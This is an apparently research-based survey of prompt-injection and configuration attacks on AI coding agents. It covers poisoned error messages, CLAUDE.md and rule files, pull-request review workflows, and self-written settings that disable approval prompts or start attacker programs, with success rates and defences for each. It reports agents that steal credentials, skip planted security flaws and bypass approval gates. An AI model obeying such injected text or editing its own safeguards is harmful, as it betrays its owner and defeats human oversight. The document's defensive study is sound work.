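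Those percentages cover only the agent's first response. The researchers did not run any tools in the simulations, so the rates give little indication of how often an approval gate or a sandbox would have stopped the command. They also report that the descriptions worked against the real products. The study dates from October 2025 and used an older model, so its rates are a poor guide to current agents. The method may stay useful for longer, because it can be repeated against any agent whose internal prompt is public, as it is with open-source agents.

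### Injection while the program is running

An agent fixing software constantly runs commands and reads their output. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), short for Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection, studies what happens when an attacker controls one of the programs that produce this output. The boundary lies between people who work on different parts of the same software. For example, one developer may run a backend, the service that stores an application's data, while another asks an agent to repair the code that uses it.

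Fu and colleagues built a small to-do application in four programming languages and gave the attacker control of the backend's replies. The victim's agent had to fix a failing test. When the agent sent a particular request, the backend returned an error with a plausible explanation and a harmful "repair" step. The ten attacks included sending a private key to another server, installing an untrusted package and loosening a file's permissions. The keys were fake and the servers belonged to the researchers, but an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action.

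The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%), which covered five models and four languages, with 15 trials of each attack. The success rates were 86.3% against GPT-5.4-mini, 95.5% against Qwen3-coder, 95.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% against Codestral-2508 and 99.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five models ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness. Most of them were about a year old when the paper appeared, and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so the strongest current models may resist the attacks better.

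Fu and colleagues isolated the effect of the channel by delivering the text of three attacks, unchanged, in three different places. They told the agent to look at the relevant material each time, so the text always reached the model.

| Where the same text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
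| The backend's reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure comes from 45 trials, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the first and last rows. The reason is probably that the reply arrives when the agent is stuck and needs a next step. Given this difference, a model's resistance to a hostile document is a poor predictor of its resistance to a hostile error message.

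The attacks succeeded less often against the commercial products than in the research harness. They succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex running GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% of the time against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 84.7% and 98.0% in the harness. Both products ran in configurations that let the agent act without human approval, so these rates apply to unattended work.

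Much of the products' resistance depended on how the attacker phrased the request. Attempts to change file permissions always failed in both products when the attacker named the operation openly. When Fu and colleagues reworded the text as general repair advice, 46.7% of attempts succeeded in Codex and 40.0% in Claude Code. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, nearly all models resisted a fake user request to upload a secrets file. But in Fu and colleagues' tests, the attack that sent a private key to another server succeeded in 93.3% of trials in Codex and 60.0% in Claude Code. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that resistance to crude injections doesn't carry over to requests that look like part of the job.

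A live program can also adapt to the agent. In a further test with three models, the attacker's interface requested details of the local network, then more about internal systems, and requested credentials only after receiving both. The agents completed all three stages in every trial. Another attack stole nothing but instructed the agent to keep retrying. After 100 rounds, GPT-5.4-mini had used 2.7 million tokens on a task that normally took about 5,500, which would greatly increase a paying customer's bill.

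Fu and colleagues call their attack direct because a live source delivers the attacker's text straight to the agent. It is still indirect prompt injection by the usual definition, since the attacker never uses the channel meant for the user.

### When people and agents see different versions

People and agents often receive the same document in different forms. A browser displays a pull request as a formatted page and leaves out the HTML comments, while an agent usually receives the full source through an API. Both work as intended, but the agent reads text that the reviewer doesn't see. One-pixel text on a web page has a similar effect, as do characters that take up no visible space.

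Formatting can also disguise who wrote a text. Muncaster reports that Tenet put formatting marks into the message and field names of its false errors. When Sentry's server returned the errors to an agent, the marks produced a structure that looked identical to Sentry's own template. The agent's version was complete, but it presented the attacker's words as Sentry's.

A developer may see only a tool's name and a short summary, while the model receives the full description. A live service can also behave differently when a developer tests it than when the agent uses it. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the backend gave ordinary answers until the agent triggered a chosen condition, so a person who tested it beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

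Stripping out hidden text, as GitHub does for its Copilot cloud agent, removes HTML comments and invisible characters but doesn't address the other differences. Attackers also don't always need to hide text, because people may be just as likely to overlook a visible false error among thousands of others. A search for hidden text, like the one by Nakibly and Babo, can therefore miss attacks in visible text.

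### A bug report that asks for a command

A visible request can be much harder to judge than a hidden instruction, which is suspicious as soon as someone finds it. Suppose whoever filed the report about plus signs in email addresses writes that the fault appears only with a certain version of a library, and asks the maintainer to install that version and run a short script. Honest users write such reports all the time, and an agent that ignored them would be bad at fixing bugs. An attacker could write the same report and name a library he controls.

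The wording alone isn't enough to tell which report is an injection, because the two may differ only in the library's name. Fu and colleagues encountered this problem when they added instructions to the prompt to try to stop their own attacks. They paired each attack with a legitimate request for the same or a similar operation.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests completed |
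|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning about unsafe text in tool output | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| The same warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| A policy restricting sensitive operations | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| The same policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The warning's weak effect is consistent with Tenet's claim that agents ran its command even after being told to ignore untrusted data. The policy stopped most attacks, but with it in place GPT-5.4-mini completed only about one legitimate request in five. A rule that blocks a kind of operation will block legitimate requests that need that operation as well as malicious ones.

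The author's identity is a better but still incomplete guide. On a public project, most honest bug reports also come from strangers, so refusing everything strangers ask would defeat the purpose of accepting reports. A familiar author can also be an attacker. In the Azure DevOps case the attacker was a contributor, and in Fu and colleagues' scenario it was a colleague or someone who had taken over a colleague's service.

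Judging by effect also has problems. An honest reporter's script might delete the maintainer's files by mistake, which would be harmful but not an attack. An injection that the model ignores is still an attempted attack, even though it has no effect. Each action can also look acceptable on its own. Manifold's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, located the problem in "the sequence and intent, driven by text that a human never saw".

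Fu and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between the authority to report and the authority to act. A backend may report that a request failed and why, but it has no authority over the files and keys on another developer's machine. Similarly, someone who files a bug report can describe what happened and suggest how to reproduce it, but only the maintainer can decide what runs on her laptop. On this view, text is an injection when its author uses it to obtain an action that he has no right to order and that the agent's owner has not authorised. The text's wording and effect are evidence of an injection but not part of the definition.

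It can still be unclear what the owner has authorised. A maintainer who asks an agent to fix an issue has surely allowed it to run the project's tests, but not to send away her private keys. It is less clear whether she has allowed it to install an unfamiliar library. Tenet's attack exploited this uncertainty. The developer had asked for the errors to be fixed, and the false report contained what looked like a fix. The agent could not have learned whether the developer would accept that package by reading the report more closely. She would have to tell it, either by listing the packages it may install in advance or by answering when the harness prompts her.

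## Project files the agent trusts as its owner's instructions

Maintainers usually write down in the project, in advance, what their agent may do. Guidance for the model goes in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, while permissions and automatic commands go in settings files, which the harness reads. Both kinds of file are stored with the code, so everyone who copies the project gets them, and anyone whose changes the project accepts can alter them.

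A settings file acts on the harness directly, while an instruction file has no effect unless the model follows it. If a setting names a command to run at startup, the harness runs it without any model checking whether the command is malicious.

| | Instruction file | Settings file |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, GEMINI.md, Cursor's rule files | Claude Code's automatic commands, its list of MCP servers, its environment variables |
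| What acts on it | The model | The harness |
| Reliability of an attack | Varies with the model and the wording | Near certain on an unpatched version |
| What can stop it | The model's refusal, approval gates, limits on tools | A check before the harness applies the setting |

CVE-2025-65099, a flaw in Claude Code, did not involve the model, so better training would not have prevented it. An ordinary software patch fixed it. Flaws of this kind are easy to confuse with prompt injection. Liu and colleagues cite this one in an article on prompt injection, and they attribute such attacks to the model's inability to separate instructions from data.

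### Settings that take effect before anyone agrees

Claude Code reads settings from a file in the repository so that a team can share one configuration. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, examined what an attacker could do with that file. They began with hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, for example to format the code after each edit.

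They wrote a harmless hook that opened the calculator when Claude Code started. A dialog asked whether they trusted the files in the folder and mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They accepted, and the calculator opened immediately. They had expected a second prompt, because Claude Code normally asks before running a shell command that the model requests.

Anthropic treated this as a fault in the dialog's wording and rewrote the warning. According to its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's vulnerability database, accepting the dialog allowed Claude Code to execute files without further confirmation, but the dialog had not made that clear. Wiz's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* lists versions before 1.0.87 as affected.

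In three other flaws, Claude Code acted before the developer had answered the dialog at all.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), a check of Yarn's version number triggered this vulnerability. Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages, reads the configuration files of the project it starts in, and those files can make it load plugins or a different copy of itself. Checking the version could therefore run code that the project's author had chosen. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code version 1.0.39.

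GitLab's entry rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, assuming that the victim does nothing. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025), classifies the victim's role as passive interaction. This is more accurate, because the developer still has to start Claude Code inside the attacker's project.

Donenfeld and Vanunu found CVE-2025-59536 while testing Anthropic's rewritten dialog, which now included a warning that a project could start MCP servers. Starting a server runs commands listed in a project file. But Claude Code also had settings that let a team approve its servers in advance, and those settings could sit in the same repository. The researchers put a fake server and the setting that approved it into one project. This time the calculator opened on top of the dialog before anyone had answered it.

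They reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version. Servers can no longer start before the developer approves them, whatever the project's settings contain.

CVE-2026-21852 let an attacker steal a developer's API key without running a command on her machine. A project's settings file could change the environment variable that sets the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing her full API key, before she answered the dialog. If the file contained the address of the attacker's server, he would receive the key as soon as she started Claude Code.

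With that key, he could run up charges on her account and reach files that her colleagues had uploaded to the same workspace, a storage area that several keys can share. The service blocked direct downloads of uploaded files, so Donenfeld and Vanunu had Claude produce an identical copy, which they could download.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in December 2025 by blocking all network requests until the developer accepts the dialog. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) lists 2.0.65 as the patched version and recorded no known exploitation when it was published.

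### Why a late dialog protects nothing

A trust dialog is an approval gate, so it can only prevent actions that the harness takes after the developer answers. In these three flaws, Claude Code read the project's configuration and acted on it before she could answer. Even if she read the warning and refused, the attacker's command had already run or her key had already been sent off the machine.

A second defect in CVE-2025-59536 was that the project's own settings determined whether its servers needed approval, so a malicious project could exempt them. Showing the dialog earlier would not have been enough if the harness still accepted that exemption. A related problem can arise later in a session if injected text gets the agent to rewrite its own settings.

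### Opening a project as an act of trust

Anthropic's handling of the hooks flaw implies that a developer who opens a project and accepts the dialog has vouched for the project's contents. After the fix, a hook could still run once the developer had accepted. According to the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an attack requires the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted directory.

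A good argument for this position is that developers already run other people's code when they build a project or run its tests, and a malicious test can do much the same damage as a malicious hook. Banning hooks would remove a useful feature and still leave developers exposed to malicious tests.

Donenfeld and Vanunu reply that developers think of settings as information about a project and rarely review them as carefully as code. Check Point argues that such files have become "active execution paths". A developer may also start an agent to find out what an unfamiliar project does, before she has any reason to trust it.

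A project can also change after the user has accepted it. According to the advisory, the dialog appears in a new directory, so a hook added in a later update may not trigger it again. Donenfeld and Vanunu list this kind of malicious pull request among the likely routes of attack, along with a colleague's compromised account.

The vendor's position is reasonable for hooks if the warning is clear and appears before they run. It does not excuse the three CVEs, because a developer who had not yet answered the warning had not agreed to trust anything. Even with a well-timed dialog, one click grants many different permissions, and people who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic told Donenfeld and Vanunu that it planned more granular controls.

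### AIShellJack: poisoned rule files in 2025

An attacker who uses an instruction file has to influence the model. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a test framework called AIShellJack to measure how often this worked. The study focused on rule files, which developers often download from public collections to give an editor the conventions of a programming language.

The researchers took five rule files from a popular collection and paired each with a real open-source project. They inserted 314 malicious instructions into these files, one at a time. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers removed openly hostile wording and presented each action as a required debugging step. They then asked the AI code editor to refactor the project and recorded the commands it ran.

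Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model by itself, ran the attacker's commands in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, the researchers also compared two named models in two editors:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 83.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |

Of the two models, Gemini was more vulnerable in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so the program around the model mattered at least as much as which of the two models it used.

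These rates are out of date, since both named models are more than a year old. The researchers had also switched off all approval prompts. They counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a command that matched the attacker's purpose, even if the command did not complete the intended action. In a manual check, 89.6% of the successes had completed it.

Success also depended heavily on the framing. The researchers repeated 20 of the attacks with different wording around the malicious instruction. In two versions that removed most of the framing, none of the 20 attacks succeeded in one and only one succeeded in the other. The headline success rate of 84% therefore depends on well-chosen wording. The developer's own request made much less difference. Across five different requests, between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded, even though some requests didn't mention the rule file, because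 the editor found and used it anyway.

### GitInject: a pull request that brings its own rules

In the AIShellJack tests, the developer had already adopted the poisoned file, but an automated reviewer can load one without anyone adopting it. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) studied workflows that review outsiders' pull requests without anyone approving the run.

Such a workflow typically begins by checking out the project as it would look if the pull request were merged. If the attacker has added a CLAUDE.md to the pull request, the checkout puts that file in the reviewing agent's working folder, and the harness loads it as the owner's guidance before the review starts. The agent then reviews the attacker's code under the attacker's instructions, even though no maintainer has accepted any of the pull request. Codex treats AGENTS.md the same way, as Google's Gemini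 CLI does GEMINI.md.

These workflows are common. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's review tool, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's. The counts do not show how many of them accept pull requests from strangers without approval.

Isbarov and colleagues tested prompt injection on real workflows, whereas most earlier tests used simulated tools. For each attempt, their program created a temporary public repository, installed the workflow, submitted the attack and let GitHub run everything as usual. It then inspected the result and deleted the repository.

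The tests covered eleven named attacks on workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, for a total of 23 combinations of attack and workflow. Fifteen of these combinations succeeded with at least one model. Each attack was run five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result.

The most informative tests delivered the same payload through an instruction file and through the body of the pull request. They tried two payloads on each of nine models, which gives 18 comparisons. In ten of these, the payload worked only through the file. In four, it worked by both routes. The remaining four comparisons came from two models that resisted both payloads by both routes.

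| Model | Attacks that succeeded through an instruction file | Attacks that succeeded through pull request or issue text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
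| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most capable Gemini model tested, but it followed the instructions in both files, so maintainers can't assume that switching to a newer model will solve the problem.

Five runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Using 95% confidence intervals, Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that succeeds all five times could have a rate as low as 56.6%. The resistance of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 is therefore promising, but an attacker who can open many pull requests might still get through.

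The difference between the two routes is much better established. In ten comparisons, five of the ten runs succeeded, and all five used the instruction file. If the route made no difference, five successes would split that way only about once in 252 times. Isbarov and colleagues also had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two payloads and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every paraphrase succeeded through CLAUDE.md and failed through the pull request body.

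### The review that missed a planted flaw

One attack used a pull request and required no stolen credential or shell command. The pull request added a module to protect a web application against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor did not intend. The module checks a secret token, but the researchers deliberately made it use an ordinary comparison, which can stop at the first wrong character. An attacker who measures the response times may therefore learn how much of a guess was right. A comment in the code falsely claimed that the comparison always took the same time.

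The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md that excluded comparisons in security code from the review, on the pretext that a separate team checked them. Claude wrote in its review that the token comparison was handled appropriately, and it raised only issues unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the same code without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

Large projects do divide reviews between teams, so an honest owner could have written the same restriction, and its wording alone is little evidence of an attack. Limiting the agent's tools doesn't help either, because the attacker wants the agent to leave something out.

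Isbarov and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to judge whether a review had missed the flaw. This could have introduced errors, but they also checked every reported verdict themselves.

### Stolen credentials and other results

In other attacks, the instruction file led the agent to find a credential and post it in its public review comment. The step that checks out a project often leaves the workflow's access token on the runner's disk, where the agent can read it. Attacks on this token succeeded against the Claude, Codex and Gemini workflows.

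The researchers also targeted the key that the Gemini workflow uses to call Google's models. Gemini CLI removes this key from the environment of the commands it starts, but a command could still read it from the Gemini CLI process. With each Gemini model, a request to read the key failed in all five runs when it was in the pull request body and succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md.

That theft depended on a change to the Gemini workflow. GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from pull requests that come from outside copies of the project. Isbarov and colleagues switched the workflow to a trigger that supplies those secrets, an option Google documents with a security warning.

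The same rule raises a question about the other results, because the Claude and Codex workflows ran on the ordinary trigger and each needs a key to call its model. Isbarov and colleagues do not explain how an outsider's pull request would get one. Some projects may therefore be safe from outsiders because the reviewer cannot start, though contributors with access to the repository could still attack them.

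Five of the eleven attacks used only the text of a pull request or an issue, with no instruction file. In the Cline workflow, which ran GPT-4o-mini, a stranger's issue got the agent to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. Another attack used a maximum-length pull request to run up the owner's bill, and it succeeded in all four vendors' workflows. With Claude Opus 4.7, one such pull request cost about $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused.

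Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks, stealing a token and misleading the reviewer, on GitLab and Hugging Face, using workflows they had written themselves. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on both platforms when delivered through CLAUDE.md. When delivered through the body of the pull request, both always failed on GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft succeeded in all five runs and the attempt to mislead the reviewer succeeded once. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent did not separate the pull request's text from the owner's instructions, but they did not confirm this.

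They reported the confirmed flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and published after the agreed period ended. They do not say which flaws the companies fixed, and warn that any individual result may have changed since.

### The hackerbot-claw attempt

Someone had already tried this attack on a real project. In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent, began attacking automated workflows in public repositories. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) identifies at least seven targets. Most of the attacks exploited ordinary scripting mistakes and involved no AI reviewer. One of these led to the takeover of the repository for Trivy, a widely used security scanner.

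The account attacked the ambient-code/platform project by opening a pull request that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter the README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. A second pull request presented similar instructions as review guidelines. The workflow checked out the attacker's version of the project and directed Claude Code to read CLAUDE.md as the master instructions.

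Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused both times. It posted warnings about the injection and recommended against merging. Sharma quotes workflow logs showing that the harness had checked out the attacker's version, and a job summary that preserved the model's reasoning. These are fairly direct evidence that the model saw the instructions and rejected them.

There is less independent confirmation. Datadog, one of the targeted companies, also describes the campaign but credits its discovery to StepSecurity, Sharma's company. Pillar Security reports that the account has disappeared and that all affected projects have fixed their workflows. StepSecurity sells protection for such workflows, but a model refusing an attack unaided does little to promote that product.

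Sharma credits the workflow's tool restrictions as a second layer of defence because they barred the agent from writing files or committing changes. But the agent could still comment on pull requests, so it could have posted the false approval if the model had obeyed.

When it refused, the model recognised from the changes under review that the pull request had supplied the instruction file. Isbarov and colleagues write that a model cannot distinguish an attacker's instruction file from the owner's once the harness has loaded it, but any agent that reviews a change to its own instructions has this clue. The clue is easier to use when the instructions call for vandalism than when they limit the scope of a review. The GitInject tests did not include Sonnet 4.6, so its response to the more plausible file is unknown.

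### What the simulators missed

Isbarov and colleagues also tested whether simulations would have predicted their results. They adapted their attacks to three existing test suites, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the verdicts in 69 cases. In live runs, 14 of these attacks had succeeded and 55 had failed.

| Simulator | Real attacks detected (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Overall agreement with live runs |
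|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

The simulators that detected nothing had the highest agreement, because most of the attacks failed in reality and these simulators predicted failure every time.

The missed attacks relied on details of a real CI runner. In a simulation, a model may follow the injected instruction and look for the stored token, but the simulated shell returns nothing because no checkout step has put a token there, so the simulator records a failed attack. False alarms occurred when a simulator did not reproduce a sandbox or network restriction that would have stopped the attack.

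In a related example, a model proposed an attack that used a failing test's error message to make a repair agent move a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outside account, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow requires. They dropped the attack from their results.

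Six of the ten tasks in the comparison were chosen because they depend on the state of a live runner, which the three suites were not designed to reproduce. The miss rates therefore do not apply to simulations in general, and a simulator that reproduced that state might do much better.

### The cost of closing the route

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that use pull requests. They also gave each protected workflow five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work it could still do.

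| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| Do not leave the access token on disk | 5 | 6 | Four misled reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the inflated bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Four misled reviews, the inflated bill |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 | 3 | Two attacks through the pull request body, the inflated bill |
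| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 | None of the nine |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | Everything, although the agent cannot merge code by itself |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 | 2 | One misled review through the pull request body, the inflated bill |
| Those three plus trusted authors only | 3 | 0 | None of the nine |

Keeping the token off the disk takes a one-line change and caused no task failures in these tests, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, with or without an agent. Restricting the agent's tools stopped the thefts, but one ordinary task failed because it needed the shell. With only five tasks, each failure lowers the score by a fifth, so the table is only a rough guide to how often tasks would fail in a busy project.

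Removing Markdown files works because CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md all use that format. It also removes genuine guidance and documentation that the reviewer may need, and the protection could fail when a vendor adds another format. Gemini CLI already loads custom commands from files in a different format, and Anthropic's review tool supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test these as attack routes, but a Markdown filter would miss them. Plugins and skills can also add instructions.

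The trusted-author rule blocked all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It doesn't protect against a poisoned file that someone has already merged, and it denies automated review to the newcomers whose work an open-source project may most want checked. A maintainer can instead approve each outside run before it starts. The attack fails if she refuses, but if she approves without noticing the instruction file, the agent follows the attacker's instructions when it reviews the pull request.

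## How permitted tools serve an attacker

An attacker who has steered the model can usually act through the tools its owner has already allowed. In tool misuse, the tool works correctly but serves the attacker's purpose. For example, an agent's file editor writes an attacker's line into a project just as it would write the developer's.

A bug in a tool makes it do something its makers never intended. In command injection, for example, a program builds a command from outside text without neutralising special characters, so part of the text runs as a separate command. A presentation at the security conference Black Hat (2026) reported at least 21 command injections in eleven coding agents, including four in Claude Code and four in Kiro, the code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In Gemini CLI on Windows, a check listed the commands in each request but missed method calls, which don't count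 as commands but can also start programs in PowerShell, a Windows shell. When a request combined a directory listing with such a call, the check found only the listing, and the other program started unnoticed.

Engineers can fix a bug like that without taking anything away from the user. But when an attacker misuses a permitted tool, there is no faulty code to fix, so engineers have to remove the permission or add a check before the agent can use it. Removing permission to edit files would leave a coding agent unable to do much of its job.

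Vulnerability records often blur this distinction. In *CVE-2025-61260*, Mill and Vanunu (2025) describe a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, as command injection. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), Codex automatically loaded two configuration files from whatever project the developer started it in and immediately ran the commands in them. This happened because Codex trusted settings from the wrong place, not because it misread special characters. The Claude Code flaws that Donenfeld and Vanunu found had much the same cause. The Codex flaw wasn't tool misuse either, because the commands ran without the model requesting anything.

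Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI released a fix thirteen days later in version 0.23.0, according to Techzine. The fix stops a project's files from redirecting Codex to a settings folder inside the project. GitLab's entry still lists 0.23.0 as affected, although Check Point tested the patch and found it worked.

### Write, then load

If an agent can write to files that other programs load and act on, an attacker can get a command to run without the agent ever requesting one. For example, an editor may take its preferences from one project file, start the MCP servers listed in another and run tasks defined in a third. Many harnesses treat a file edit as less dangerous than a shell command because editing is the agent's main job, a text file does nothing by itself, and a developer can usually undo a bad change.

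Here the agent creates the malicious file during the session, whereas in the attacks on Claude Code's settings the file arrived with the project. The project can therefore be clean when the developer opens it and accepts the trust dialog.

| | GitHub Copilot | Cursor | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2025-54135 | CVE-2026-10591 |
| File the agent writes | The project's editor settings | The list of MCP servers | The project's task file |
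| When it takes effect | Immediately | Immediately | When someone opens the folder |
| Effect | Approval prompts stop, so the agent can run any command | Cursor starts the attacker's program as if it were a server | Kiro runs the attacker's task |
| Fix | August 2025 | Version 1.3, 29 July 2025 | Version 0.11, advisory of 2 June 2026 |

### Copilot: switching off the questions

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, describes the Copilot flaw in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. He noticed that Copilot could create and edit project files without asking, and that its edits went straight to disk without waiting for review. He then looked for a project setting worth changing and found an experimental one that turned off every confirmation. Microsoft had included this setting in the ordinary release of VS Code, the editor Copilot was running in.

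In Rehberger's demonstration, text planted in a source file told Copilot to turn on a setting that disables approval prompts and then run a command. The setting took effect as soon as it was saved to disk. The attack used two permitted tools, with the file edit removing the approval check on the shell. It worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. Rehberger also tried writing the instructions in invisible characters, which worked much less reliably because models often refused to follow them.

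Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, then fixed it in its August update. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists 17.14.12 as the first safe version of Visual Studio 2022, Microsoft's larger editor. The official record at MITRE listed no known exploitation as of the day after Microsoft published the flaw. Rehberger credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzouk with finding it independently, which suggests an attacker could have found it too.

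Microsoft also classifies this flaw as command injection, in a description reproduced in stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). That label suggests sanitizing input as the fix, but nothing in Rehberger's account was malformed. The setting was valid, and Copilot had permission to write it.

In a post of 27 November 2025, which the tracking service Intruder reproduces, Marzouk wrote that he had bypassed the August patch. Microsoft patched the bypass (CVE-2025-64660).

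### Cursor: an edit that runs before the answer

Abu (2025) calls the Cursor flaw CurXecute in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*. In the scenario SC Media relays, the attacker posts a message in a public channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. A developer asks Cursor to summarise her messages, and the agent reads the attacker's text through an MCP server. The text includes a request to "improve" the file that lists her MCP servers. Each entry in that file includes the command that starts the server, so a new entry can start any program the attacker chooses.

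Cursor showed the developer the proposed edit, but rejecting it made no difference because the edit was already on disk and the command had already run. Cursor's advisory, as SecurityWeek explains it, instead places the fault in Cursor not requiring approval to create a sensitive MCP file. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31649 · Cursor · Cursor* (2025) adds that the attack worked only if the file did not already exist.

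Both explanations can be true, but they need different fixes. Asking the developer to approve the new file would be useless if Cursor still wrote it before the developer answered.

Abu's employer, Aim Security, reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 with a fix on 29 July. Positive Technologies lists every version before 1.3.9 as affected, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum.

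Claude Code later had a similar gap. In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber found that its Linux sandbox blocked writes to a project's settings file only if the file already existed. If it didn't, a command inside the sandbox could create the file, whose contents would run outside the sandbox at the next session. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-25725, in January 2026.

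### Kiro: the same flaw three times

AWS released Kiro in July 2025, and Rehberger exploited it the same day. In Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, he describes how injected text could get the agent to either add shell commands to the list Kiro runs without asking or register a malicious MCP server.

AWS responded with an approval prompt for those writes. But according to The Hacker News' *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026), the prompt appeared only in Supervised mode. In Autopilot, the default mode, Kiro could still write the server list without approval.

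The security companies Intezer and Kodem Security found that route still open months later. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a web page that looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained instructions in tiny white text. Kiro asked the developer for permission to fetch the page, and she agreed. Kiro then added a server to its configuration and started it. The researchers' harmless test program began reporting the computer's name, user and operating system every ten seconds.

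The developer had approved only the fetch. Kiro sometimes displayed a warning that its server configuration had changed, but it reloaded the configuration file regardless of her answer.

Fishbein reports success within one or two attempts, but in the demonstration the developer asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. That gives the page more authority than a request to summarize it would, which may have made the attack easier. Starting an unfamiliar program without asking is still a flaw in Kiro, because developers expect an agent to ask first even when they have told it to follow setup instructions.

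Intezer reported the flaw in February 2026 and later confirmed that version 0.11.130 had fixed it. AWS has not assigned a CVE to Intezer's finding or to Rehberger's.

The security company Cymulate found another flaw, CVE-2026-10591, which involves a file that defines tasks such as building the project. A task in this file can start automatically when someone opens the folder, so text that the agent writes may run in a later session, even if nobody uses the agent then. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) attributes the flaw to insufficient restrictions on Kiro's file-writing tool. The flaw affected every version of Kiro before 0.11, and the only remedy AWS offered was to upgrade.

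Kiro now asks for approval in either mode before writing to any file on a protected list, which includes the server list and the task file. AWS's documentation describes Supervised mode as "a code review workflow, not a security control". That description is fair, but AWS's first fix had relied on Supervised mode.

A list of protected files works only if it includes every file that some program will act on. AWS can list the files that Kiro itself loads, but developers also install extensions and other agents. Rehberger points out that developers often use several agents on one project, so one agent could rewrite another's settings.

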